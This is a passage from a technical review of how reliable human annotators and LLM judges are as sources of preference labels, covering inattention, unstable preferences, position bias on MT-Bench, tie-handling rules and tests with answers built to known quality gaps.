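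Easy test questions can even fail to detect inattention if annotators mostly guess when a choice is hard. The θ model assumes this doesn't happen, since it uses the same θ for every pair. An annotator who thinks about every easy pair but guesses on 40% of the hard ones would pass an easy test, and the guesses would look like low sensitivity. Testing for this requires close pairs with known answers. A reward model's confidence can't identify such pairs, so the answers have to come from a reference measure such as unit tests.

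A lapse rate also depends on how the company pays, so a rate measured under one payment scheme may not apply under another. Both papers treat θ as the annotator's choice, because attention takes effort and the company can't observe it directly. Suppose annotators earn a bonus for scoring above a fixed mark. The more items the company checks, the less luck affects the score, so annotators can safely let their effort fall closer to the minimum needed for the bonus.

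### Labels without a settled preference

Even an attentive annotator may have no stable preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotation responses into four types:

- *Non-attitudes* come from people who have no real view but answer anyway.
- *Constructed preferences* are judgments that people put together on the spot, based on whatever stands out.
- *Measurement artifacts* reflect a problem with the task, such as an instruction that the annotator misunderstood.
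- *Genuine preferences* reflect what the annotator values, though some are more settled than others.

The researchers suggest telling them apart by checking whether a person answers the same way later, when the wording or order changes, and across different items that involve the same value. These checks can't detect that two people understand "helpful" differently if each uses their own meaning consistently.

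The researchers tried the first check on PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot responses. They started with 136 pairs of similar items whose scores, both from the same person, differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The responses differed in just over half of these pairs, so the person may have had a good reason for the different scores. Restricting the set to items with the same prompt, response and model left 44 cases. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

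Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They relied on their own reading of the content, since nobody can observe what the annotators were thinking. Careless clicking could also explain why an annotator scored a greeting at 10 and then at 100. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are in general.

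In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators based in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. To test the effect of wording, the researchers compared ratings for three pairs of prompts that they considered to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

Random answers could produce large individual differences, but they should leave the average ratings of the two versions about equal. In two of the pairs, the averages were within about a point of each other. In the third, about tampering with a nuclear reactor, they differed by 15 points. This looks like an effect of wording, provided that the two requests are equivalent.

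Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they remain among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items. If so, golden questions won't identify these annotators.

#### Inconsistency with a direction

*PluriHarms* measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy or self-harm, then divided this by the variation expected in a random set of the same person's ratings. Annotators with higher ratios, who were less consistent, gave lower harm ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half did.

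A lapse model doesn't explain this pattern well. In a paired comparison, random answers are equally likely to favour either response, so lapses move the split towards 50/50. On a scale from 0 to 100, random ratings average about 50, so they lower the average rating of very harmful prompts and raise that of harmless ones. If most prompts were harmful, lapses could lower a person's average, but probably not by 13 points. If attentive ratings averaged 70, for example, the less consistent half would need a lapse rate 65 percentage points higher than the other half's to produce that gap.

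But the more permissive annotators may have higher ratios because they made finer distinctions between prompts that share a theme but differ in severity, not because they were inconsistent. Someone who rates the mildest self-harm prompt 30 and the worst 100 will have a higher ratio and a lower average than someone who rates them all near 100, even if neither person's ratings ever change. The random baseline adjusts for how widely a person uses the scale, but it doesn't remove this problem.

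The finding that filtering changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts is also hard to interpret. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and recorded whether most of them rated its harm above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the less consistent annotators changed the label for only about 11% of prompts.

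We would expect some changes anyway, because the more consistent half of the annotators gave higher ratings, which would push borderline prompts over the threshold. Without a reference measure, the changes don't show which majority was right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

These findings concern harm and values, and they come from ratings of single items rather than choices between two responses. *PluriHarms* annotators rated prompts without seeing any response. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Even for harm, many ratings seem to reflect lasting individual views, since *PluriHarms* reports that personalized methods predicted them better than consensus-based methods did.

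In paired comparisons, a non-attitude would act like a lapse whose probability depends on the content. An annotator might choose at random between two polite greetings but always notice a wrong answer to a maths problem. A single lapse rate λ for each annotator can't represent that difference.

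## MT-Bench judges: position bias and the gap between models

Swapping the order of the responses exposes annotators who always click on the same side, and it is also a common check on LLM judges. It takes only one more call, and many judges change their choice. They probably do so mainly when the responses are close in quality, but the best-known evidence for this is weaker than it looks because it measures closeness with the judges' own verdicts.

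### GPT-4 and human voters in 2023

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of these answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the team counted the result as a tie if its choice changed with the order.

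Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter on 85% of pairs, and two human voters agreed on 81%. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose with the difference between the two models' win rates, from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Leaving out ties removed about 35% of the votes. Most of these probably concerned close pairs, so the 70% is likely to overstate agreement on evenly matched models. These results are now historical, since they describe the GPT-4 of 2023 judging models such as Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B.

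A win rate averages over many questions, so we can infer little about any single pair of answers from the difference between two win rates. Suppose two models have the same quality spread, s, and one is better by s on average. Under the normal model used earlier, the weaker model still writes the better answer 24% of the time. About 22% of the pairs differ in quality by less than 0.5s, compared with 28% when the models are equally good.

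High agreement about unequal models therefore doesn't require much skill at judging individual answers. If GPT-4 and a human voter each choose the stronger model's answer 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of pairs, even if their exceptions never overlap. With evenly matched models, knowing the usual winner doesn't help, and guessing would produce 50% agreement. So the 70% agreement on these models is better evidence that GPT-4 and people noticed the same differences between individual answers than the near-100% agreement on unequal ones.

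Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias on much closer pairs, using two GPT-3.5 samples for each first-turn question. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders for 65% of these pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and the first version of Claude for 24%. When the order mattered, all three mostly favoured the first answer. Part of Claude's preference was for the name "Assistant A", since renaming the assistants cut the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer from 75% to 11%. Adding three worked examples to the instructions raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, though the team warns that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate.

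### Fifteen judges in both orders

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a much larger test, with 15 LLM judges and over 150,000 evaluations on MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. Each comparison paired a model's answer with a fixed baseline, which was Vicuna-13B's answer on MT-Bench and a human's on DevBench. The judges saw every pair in both orders.

Position consistency is the share of pairs for which a judge reaches the same result in both orders. On MT-Bench it ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Random variation between calls explains little of the inconsistency in the stronger judges. GPT-4o, for example, almost always repeated its verdict on the same prompt, but its result changed with the order of the responses on 24% of pairs.

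Shi and colleagues then asked whether consistency depends on the quality gap, which they estimated from the verdicts. A model's overall win rate counts a consistent win over the baseline as 1, and a tie or an inconsistent result as ½. The estimated gap is

δq = |overall win rate − ½|

This is 0 for a model that does as well as the baseline and ½ for a model that wins all of its comparisons in both orders or loses all of them.

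On MT-Bench, every judge's consistency followed a U shape when plotted against overall win rate, with the lowest consistency near a win rate of ½. The team then used a regression to predict consistency for each combination of judge, model and task. The table uses the paper's sums of squares to show how much the unexplained variation grows when one variable is removed.

| Variable removed | MT-Bench | DevBench |
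|---|---|---|
| Quality gap, δq | 25% | 24% |
| Judge | 25% | 153% |
| Model that wrote the answer | 3% | 3% |
| Task | 2% | not in the final regression |
| Length of the answers | 0.1% | 0.5% |

On MT-Bench, δq accounts for as much of the variation as the judge's identity does. The judge matters more on DevBench because consistency varies more between judges there, from 23% for Claude 3 Haiku to 89% for Llama 3.3 70B. Shi and colleagues note that many individual results lie far from the trend and suggest that other factors contribute. But the remaining scatter on MT-Bench has a standard deviation of about 14 points, roughly what chance would produce with ten questions per data point.

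The direction of the bias varied more between judges. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second answer on MT-Bench, but less so as δq grew. GPT-3.5 had almost no overall bias at any gap, yet its result changed on 30% of pairs when the answers were swapped. It must have favoured the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, so a single value of b describes it poorly.

### What position bias does to accuracy

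The choice curve predicts that a position bias should matter less as the gap widens. For a judge with normal noise and no lapses, accuracy averaged over both orders is

½[Φ((δ + b)/σ_c) + Φ((δ − b)/σ_c)]

where σ_c is again the noise in a comparison and the two terms cover the two orders. The table gives the results for a bias as large as the noise, b = σ_c.

| Gap, in multiples of σ_c | Accuracy without bias | Accuracy with bias | Points lost | Same choice in both orders, with bias |
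|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 62% | 7 | 38% |
| 1 | 84% | 74% | 10 | 52% |
| 2 | 98% | 92% | 6 | 84% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 1 | 98% |

(The last column assumes that the judge misjudges a pair by the same amount in both orders, which suits judges that rarely change their answer to an identical prompt. The choice then changes with the order whenever the perceived gap is smaller than the bias.)

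At a gap of 3σ_c, the better response nearly always wins in either slot, and the bias lowers accuracy by one percentage point. At 0.5σ_c, the bias is larger than the gap and often decides the result. The loss in accuracy peaks at about ten points when the gap is slightly above σ_c, where an unbiased judge would be right about 86% of the time. The loss is smaller on the closest pairs because even an unbiased judge does little better than guess on those.

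Counting inconsistent results as half a win for each side doesn't recover the lost accuracy. A judge that changes its choice when the responses are swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other, so counting half a win gives the same average as the formula.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive what this does to estimates of sensitivity, using the logistic curve. Let D be the probability of choosing the first of two equally good responses minus the probability of choosing the second. If someone averages over both orders and leaves b out of the fitted curve, the apparent sensitivity near a tie is the true sensitivity multiplied by

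1 − D²

A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its apparent sensitivity is only 36% of its true sensitivity. Such a judge may therefore appear to be one of the worst available even if it is quite good at telling responses apart.

The team estimated position biases on one set of questions, and sensitivities on another, with and without the bias in the model. For Llama 4 Scout, including the bias raised the estimated sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67. Across 15 judges, the changes in sensitivity matched the formula almost perfectly, but this mostly confirms the algebra, because the same bias estimates enter both the prediction and the refitted curves. A comparison with 1,689 human votes is a more independent check. The LLM verdicts ranked claude-v1 above GPT-4 on MT-Bench without a position term, but adding one put all six models in the same order as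 the human votes did. This evidence is limited, since only the top two models changed places.

A high rate of changed choices can show that position matters even when the quality gaps are unknown. Suppose that an unbiased judge picks one response with probability p, independently on each call. It makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below ½. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of the responses for a panel of judges from four model families, and 55.4% of the results reversed, which is more than independent random errors can explain.

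### Why δq partly guarantees the result

Shi and colleagues' plots look like what the formula predicts, but their measure of the gap would produce part of the pattern anyway. An inconsistent result counts as half a win, which pulls the overall win rate towards ½ and makes δq smaller. If no judge declares a tie, the definitions imply

δq = consistency × |consistent win rate − ½|

where the consistent win rate is the share of consistent results that the model won.

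If a model wins 90% of the consistent results, δq is 0.32 with a judge that is consistent on 80% of pairs and 0.16 with a judge that is consistent on 40%. The estimated gap halves even though the answers are the same and the model wins the same share of the consistent results.

δq can therefore never exceed half the consistency. On a plot of consistency against overall win rate, every point has to lie on or above a V with its tip at ½. Some of the U shape in each judge's plot was inevitable, and so was some of the regression's link between δq and consistency. The paper doesn't separate this part from any real effect of quality.

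Shi and colleagues decided against using the consistent win rate alone because it leaves out inconsistent results, which may come from responses of similar quality. That reason assumes the relationship that the regression is meant to test. The consistent win rate also becomes erratic when consistency is low. If a judge is consistent on only three of ten questions, the win rate can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so it can't show that two models are equally good.

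A tie option would weaken the link between consistency and win rate, because a tie in both orders counts as consistent but moves the win rate towards ½. The paper is inconsistent about whether the MT-Bench judges could choose a tie, since its main text describes two options and an appendix describes three.

Measuring the gap by an outside standard would avoid the problem, because a judge's inconsistency couldn't change the measurement. If consistency still rose with the gap, the difference in quality would have to be part of the explanation.

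### Human ratings as an outside standard

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) ran this test on 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays. Teachers had already compared the reading texts for ease of understanding, which gave each text a score, and human graders had marked the essays from 1 to 6. Six fairly small LLM judges then compared pairs of texts and pairs of essays, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the judges made the same choice both times.

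| Judge | Texts, closest quarter of pairs | Texts, widest quarter | Essays, same mark | Essays, one mark apart | Essays, two or more apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 78% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 73% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 76% | 94% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 32% | 53% |
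| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 81% | 95% |

Consistency rose with the human-rated gap for every judge on both sets. This is much better evidence than δq that judges change their choices mainly on close pairs. It comes from school writing and mostly small models, so it doesn't show how steep the relationship is for chatbot answers or for the strongest judges. Errors in the human ratings probably make the differences in consistency look smaller than they are, because they put some pairs in the wrong group.

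Five of the six judges also chose the same essay in both orders for at least 62% of pairs with equal marks. Their choices may reflect real differences that a six-point scale is too coarse to record, or a consistent bias toward something irrelevant, such as length.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern for passages that people had graded for relevance to a query. Ties became more common as the two grades got closer. In about 75% of the ties, the model made contradictory choices in the two orders with confidence above 0.95 both times, so confidence was little help in finding the close pairs. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) applies the order check to answers constructed to differ in quality. The next section covers this way of constructing answers.

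The direction of the bias can depend on the task as well as the judge. Among the pairs where GPT-5.4 mini's choice changed with the order, it favoured the first slot on 97% of the reading-text pairs but only 3% of the essay pairs. A value of b estimated on one kind of text could therefore have the wrong sign for another.

Recent judges also differ greatly in position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of choosing the first slot was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while Qwen 3 8B's was 19 points away. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second slot when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries. Of 908 pairs classed as showing position bias, it chose the second slot in both orders on 794 and the first slot in both orders on one. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges instead favoured the first slot on average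 in every language and on every criterion, with consistency between 59% and 73%.

#### Rankings can survive a strong bias

Brocai and Becker argue from their results that overall consistency is a poor way to choose a judge. Gemma 3 4B made the same choice in both orders on only 22% of the reading-text pairs, and on the rest it always picked whichever text came first. Yet the ranking built from its results correlated with the teachers' scores at 0.68, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Gemma's few consistent pairs tended to have wide quality gaps, and they were enough to put the texts in roughly the right order.

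Across the 12 combinations of judge and data set, consistency on the pairs with the widest gaps correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. Consistency on the closest pairs correlated at only 0.25, which isn't statistically significant with so few cases. Brocai and Becker therefore argue that measures of a judge should account for the size of the gap, though they don't recommend a specific measure.

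That recommendation also applies to preference labels, but the reassurance about rankings applies less readily. A ranking of 200 texts can use many comparisons with large quality gaps, while a preference data set made of same-policy pairs has few, and training uses each label individually. Labels from a judge like Gemma 3 4B would therefore mostly reflect which response came first.

### Ties can change the measured accuracy

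Developers who collect several verdicts per pair also have to decide how to handle ties. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) analyse a judge that votes four times, twice with the responses in each order. Under the strict rule, the judge selects a response only if it gets most of the votes, so a 2–2 split produces no answer.

The paper's example compares two judges that each vote for the correct answer 60% of the time on average. The first judge's rate is 60% in both orders, while the second's is 100% in one order and 20% in the other. The strict accuracies come from the paper, and the other columns follow from the same calculation.

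| Chance of a correct vote in each order | Correct under the strict rule | Wrong | 2–2 split | Correct if a coin decides splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 47.5% | 17.9% | 34.6% | 64.8% |
| 100% and 20% | 36.0% | 0% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

The position-dependent judge does worse than the other judge under the strict rule but better with a coin toss. It never selects the wrong answer, because two of its four votes are always right, but it fails to decide nearly two-thirds of the time. A developer who looked only at errors would prefer it, even though the other judge makes more correct decisions under the strict rule.

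The example holds the average chance of a correct vote at 60%, so it doesn't show that position bias improves accuracy. The two-order formula instead holds the quality gap fixed. At a fixed gap, adding a bias lowers the average chance of a correct vote, so a real judge would usually lose accuracy before anyone applied a rule for ties.

Feng and colleagues found the effect of the tie rule in real verdicts when they lowered the sampling temperature of one judge, Qwen3.6-27B, from 1 to 0 on 40 pairs with known correct answers. The share of 2–2 splits rose from 19.1% to 38.8%. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points under the strict rule and rose by 8.0 points with a coin toss, although neither change was clearly different from zero. The difference between the two estimates, 9.84 points (95% interval 1.7 to 18.0), is half the increase in splits. For a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, splits rose only from 6.9%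 to 7.8%, and the choice of rule made almost no difference.

A lower temperature removes random variation between calls but can leave the position bias in place. A judge that used to waver on a close pair may then pick the first response every time, which gives each response two votes after the swap. Qwen's verdicts fit this explanation. Splits rose by 36.8 points on pairs where its votes at temperature 1 had only weakly favoured either answer, and by 0.7 points where they had clearly favoured the correct one. (This again measures closeness with the judge's own votes, although here the votes came from separate calls.)

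In five sets of verdicts at temperature zero, Qwen produced 929 such splits, and in 905 of them all four votes went to the response shown first. A developer who made only one call per pair wouldn't see any splits, and in those 905 cases the preference label would record only the order of the responses.

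## Answers built with known quality differences: a 2026 test of LLM judges

Brocai and Becker measured quality gaps with teachers' and graders' ratings, which contain errors. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* instead used answers written to a specification, so the researchers knew in advance which answer in each pair was better and by how many requirements.

### The checklist ladder

Each task has a checklist of required elements in a fixed order. The answers form a ladder, each containing everything in the one below it plus one more element. The quality gap between two answers is the number of extra elements, from one to five. The answer with more elements is better regardless of how much each element matters, because it has everything the other one has. Answers to the same task are matched in length, so a judge can't succeed by picking the longer one.

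Two other kinds of pair have no quality gap. In reworded pairs, both answers meet the same requirements in different words. Duplicates are two copies of one text, so a judge that prefers one copy is reacting to something other than the content. The researchers call such preferences "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in total darkness.

Three open-weight models judged each pair in both orders and could call a tie. Each model is labeled with its family and its size in billions of parameters. A tie counts as a miss when one answer is better.

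| | Llama8B | Qwen14B | Qwen32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duplicates called a tie, out of 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Calls on reworded pairs that gave a preference | 100% | 99% | 26% |
| One extra requirement detected | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Five extra requirements detected | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama8B called every ordinary duplicate a tie, yet it never called a tie on a reworded pair. Recognizing that two texts are identical is evidently much easier than recognizing that they are equally good. A developer who tested the judges only with ordinary duplicates would have passed all three. (Llama8B also chose a winner in all 80 calls where both answers were blank, which neither Qwen model did.)

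### Slot or wording?

A judge's preference on a reworded pair can come from the responses' position or wording, and swapping the order helps to separate the two. The table sorts the 60 reworded pairs by what each judge did across both orders. Some counts follow from the rates the researchers report.

| Result across both orders | Llama8B | Qwen14B | Qwen32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same slot both times | 58 | 32 | 5 |
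| Same answer both times | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| A preference in one order, a tie in the other | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| A tie both times | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Llama8B's preferences come almost entirely from the slot. Qwen14B's 32–27 split could reflect a mixture of slot preference and stable content preference, as the researchers describe it, or arbitrary choices. A judge that chose at random on every call would pick the same slot on about half of the pairs and the same answer on the other half. Repeating the calls without swapping the answers would help distinguish the two explanations, because arbitrary choices that vary from call to call would change even without the swap.

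Qwen32B never chose the same answer in both orders. On 21 pairs it chose an answer in one order and rated the pair a tie in the other. A slight preference for one position and a slight preference for one answer's wording could cause this by adding up in one order and canceling in the other, but random variation between calls would look similar.

A stable preference between reworded answers isn't always a mistake. The checklist defines the two as equal, but one may be clearer, and in many applications clarity is part of quality.

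### When the smallest step is too easy

To find each judge's 75% threshold, the researchers fitted a curve that was not allowed to fall as the gap widened. Llama8B's threshold was four requirements, with an interval from 2.7 to 4. The two Qwen judges were already above 75% at one requirement, the smallest gap tested, so their thresholds are known only to be one requirement or less.

If Qwen14B's choices follow the normal curve described earlier, its score of 100 out of 100 suggests a threshold below about 0.4 of a requirement, based on the lower end of the 95% interval for its detection rate (96.3%). This is only an upper limit, and nobody has checked the curve below one requirement. For β, the perfect score gives only a lower limit, because every steeper curve fits at least as well.

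The two Qwen judges' detection rates don't show that Qwen14B is more sensitive either. Qwen32B made no wrong choices at one requirement and lost its six points by calling ties. Qwen14B rarely called a tie, even when the answers were equal, so it could lose few points that way.

At five requirements, all three judges have a d′ of 3.38 because each got all 20 calls right. A standard correction for perfect scores, applied to ten calls in each order, gives 3.38 to any judge that makes no errors, so the value reflects the size of the test. Twenty correct calls out of 20 are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 84%.

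### A stricter instruction to call ties

The researchers then told Qwen32B, in a stricter prompt, to call a tie whenever the answers differed only in wording, style, fluency, verbosity or surface form.

| Qwen32B | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Preference on reworded pairs | 26% | 0% |
| One extra requirement: detected | 94% | 50% |
| One extra requirement: tie | 6% | 50% |
| One extra requirement: wrong choice | 0% | 0% |
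| Five extra requirements: detected | 100% | 100% |

The strict prompt eliminated the false preferences, but it also turned almost half of the correct detections into ties. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer does with ties. Suppose a data set has 500 reworded pairs and 500 pairs that differ by one requirement, each judged once. If the developer discards ties, the ordinary prompt would produce about 600 labels, including about 130 that record a preference between equal answers. The strict prompt would produce 250 labels, all correct. If the developer instead breaks ties with a coin flip, accuracy on the one-requirement pairs would be 97% with the ordinary prompt and 75% with the strict one.

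A natural explanation from signal detection theory is that the judge may detect differences as well as before but require a larger one before it names a winner. This threshold, called the criterion, can change without affecting sensitivity. The researchers interpreted the result this way in the first version of the paper, but later withdrew the claim that the criterion had moved without any loss of sensitivity.

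A simple model shows why the data can't settle the question. In this model, the judge perceives each gap with normally distributed noise and calls a tie when the perceived gap is below a cut-off. Under the ordinary prompt, the 26% preference rate on equal pairs implies a cut-off of 1.13 standard deviations of the noise. The 94% detection rate then implies that a gap of one requirement equals 2.69 standard deviations.

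Under the strict prompt, 50% detection means that the cut-off equals the perceived size of one requirement. If that size is still 2.69, the judge should express a preference in about one of 120 calls on reworded pairs, which fits well with the observed count of zero. If the size had fallen to 2.25, the expected count would be about three, with a 5% chance of seeing none. Any size above 2.69 also fits. The results are therefore compatible with a moderate loss of discrimination, no change or an improvement.

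The perfect accuracy among non-ties doesn't help much, because a cautious judge rarely names the wrong winner. In this model, even if one requirement made a difference of just 1.5 standard deviations, the judge would name the wrong winner in only about one call in 750.

Failing to find a change isn't evidence that nothing changed. Showing that discrimination stayed the same would require an equivalence test, in which researchers set in advance the largest change they would consider negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

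### Pairs from RewardBench 2

The ladder answers are artificial, so the researchers also used the RewardBench 2 benchmark, which labels responses as better or worse. They chose 102 items that they hadn't used before and tested two judge configurations, each with a neutral and a strict prompt. None of the four combinations produced a preference between exact duplicates.

On pairs with a labelled winner, the researchers required the lower confidence limit on the detection rate to reach 75%. Both configurations passed with the neutral prompt. With the strict prompt, the lower limits were 53.9% and 74.5%, so both failed. A configuration can therefore look perfect on duplicates and still miss too many real differences, as Qwen32B did on the ladder. The researchers caution that a lower limit below 75% doesn't prove that a judge is defective.

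The researchers later tried two more configurations on the same items. One, which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, passed the detection test with the neutral prompt but preferred one of two duplicates in 2 of 102 cases, which was enough to leave it uncertified on duplicates. Even 0 out of 102 would rule out only rates of such preferences above about 3%.

In a further test on 485 items, one configuration passed both standards with both prompts. With the strict prompt, however, it matched the benchmark's label on only 58 of the 154 items (38%) about following precise instructions. If the overall standard was again 75%, it must have matched at least 92% of the other labels. The prompt may partly explain the low score, because it told the judge to ignore differences of form, and precise instructions often concern form, such as a word limit or a banned letter.

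These items are more realistic than the ladder, but the benchmark doesn't record how much better the winning answer is. They can show whether a judge picks the labelled winner often enough, but not how its accuracy rises with the quality gap.

#### Equal pairs in code

Code provides a firmer standard of equality than a checklist, because two differently written programs can both be correct. In a small exploratory test of 32 programming tasks, judges compared either two verified implementations or a verified one and a faulty one. With both the neutral and the strict prompt, Qwen3.8 called a tie on every equal pair and chose the correct program in 92% of the unequal pairs. gpt-oss made no errors. The strict prompt didn't reduce accuracy, probably because a bug is more than a difference in style.

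The researchers then showed the judge a third program that it couldn't choose. When this program was faulty and the other two were correct, Qwen3.8's tie rate fell from 100% to 86% with the neutral prompt and to 97% with the strict one. How often a judge calls a tie can therefore depend on what else it is shown, even when the two programs being compared stay the same.

### Is one requirement always the same amount of quality?

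Answers higher on the ladder are always better by the checklist, but the steps are not necessarily the same size. A recipe that leaves out the oven temperature is worse than one that leaves out a serving suggestion, though each lacks one element. Pairs that differ by one requirement also come from every level of the ladder, while pairs that differ by five can only compare the bottom with the top. Because the answers are matched for length, one that meets fewer requirements probably contains more padding, and a judge could notice the padding instead of the missing element.

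Only Llama8B's results allow even a rough check. With equal steps, a normal curve and no position bias, 61% detection at one requirement would put its threshold at 2.4 requirements and its detection rate at five requirements at 92%. Its measured threshold was 4, and Llama8B got all 20 five-requirement calls right. Unequal steps could make detection rise slowly at first and then steeply, but under the two-order accuracy formula, so could Llama8B's strong position bias.

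#### A scale that models ignored

A much larger experiment gives reason to doubt that models respond to constructed units at all. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic called FlipAct, which asks a model whether using a given tool is wise in a given situation. The model answers yes or no instead of comparing two responses.

A rule scores the evidence for each answer. A very dry room, for example, is two steps below normal. A humidifier adds two steps of moisture and brings the room to normal, which gives a score of +2. An industrial dehumidifier removes three steps and leaves the room three steps further from normal, which gives −3. Yes is correct whenever the score is above zero. In a dangerously wet room, the correct answers reverse, so a model can't succeed just by knowing what each tool does.

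The researchers fitted this curve to each model's answers, with u as the evidence score:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(u − τ)))

The slope, a, is the model's sensitivity and corresponds to β. The crossing point, τ, is the score at which the fitted curve reaches 50%, and corresponds to −b in the choice curve. A model with a positive τ outputs "yes" less often than it should under the rule.

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models. In the 21 with reasoning turned off and a well-determined crossing point, the median rates of yes answers were:

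| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The rate of yes answers jumps between scores of −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. At 0, the tool works in the right direction but overshoots, so the correct answer is no. No model said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1, and a simple step predicted new answers about as well as the logistic curve. In nine of the 21 models, the rate never reached 50%, so τ marks a point on the fitted curve that the data never reach. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign of τ and its rank among models.

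The numbers on a constructed scale may thus have no counterpart in how a model decides. If noisy perception of the score had caused the errors, large scores should have produced fewer errors than small scores. These errors don't prove that checklist steps fail in the same way, because the questions convey the size of a problem only through words such as "slightly" and "very", and the size of a tool's effect only through its name. But a good logistic fit wouldn't prove that the steps are equal units. To test that, researchers need to look at the rate at each step, but the two Qwen judges were too close to perfect at the first step for their rates to show much.

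#### Separating the answer word from the evidence

FlipAct also has a counterpart to swapping the order. A model might answer "no" because its threshold for evidence is high or because it is biased toward the word "no". To separate the two, the researchers reversed some questions, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it. A bias toward "no" raises the crossing point on the original questions and lowers it on the reversed ones. If a model crosses at +3 on the original questions and −3 on the reversed ones, its bias is three points and its evidence threshold is zero.

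Four of the 16 models the researchers tested were close to this pattern. After the researchers removed the word preference, the other 12 still required more evidence than the rule does.

Dong and colleagues also ran the kind of equivalence test that the strict-prompt comparison needed. They shifted the criterion of four models by training each one to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activity they had nudged towards yes. Sensitivity didn't change significantly in any model. The equivalence test showed that the change was within ±0.12 for two models, but it was inconclusive for the other two, even with 940 test questions per model. One of the first two, gemma-3-12b, had an original sensitivity of 0.36, so a change of 0.12 would be a third of it. The strict-prompt comparison had far fewer calls, so it could hardly have established whether sensitivity stayed the same.

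### What people make of natural and altered pairs

No people rated the ladder answers, so it is unknown whether people would call the reworded pairs equal or notice one missing requirement. In *DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026), five raters, two of them with professional experience in drama, judged Chinese five-episode dramas written by four language models. They compared scenes, episodes or whole series without knowing the source of each, and could answer that a pair was hard to distinguish.

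In each of the 135 natural pairs in the main set, two different models wrote the texts from the same brief. The last column shows what five raters choosing at random would produce.

| Raters who agreed | Natural pairs | Share | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 81 | 60% | 6% |
| Four of five | 33 | 24% | 31% |
| Three of five | 21 | 16% | 63% |

Two raters picked at random would agree on about 80% of these pairs, roughly as often as the raters in *TaP* who compared responses from different models.

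Zhang and Su treat a four-to-one vote as a settled preference because removing any one rater can't overturn it, but another panel might vote differently. If all 21 pairs that split three to two were true ties, we would expect about ten other ties to have split four to one by chance. That is nearly a third of the 33 four-to-one votes.

To make the altered pairs, the researchers damaged one feature of a drama and left the rest unchanged. For example, they removed the hook at the end of an episode or gave one character's lines to another. A majority of raters confirmed the intended loss of quality in 27 of 30 pairs.

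Altered pairs have an intended winner, so that 90% measures something different from the agreement on natural pairs. Individual raters may also have been right less than 90% of the time, since a majority of five independent raters who are each right 75% of the time would reach 90%. The vote counts for the altered pairs are available only combined with those for 66 natural pairs in a first batch. Of the 96 pairs in that batch, all five raters agreed on 54, four agreed on 20, three agreed on 21, and the remaining pair split two, two and one.

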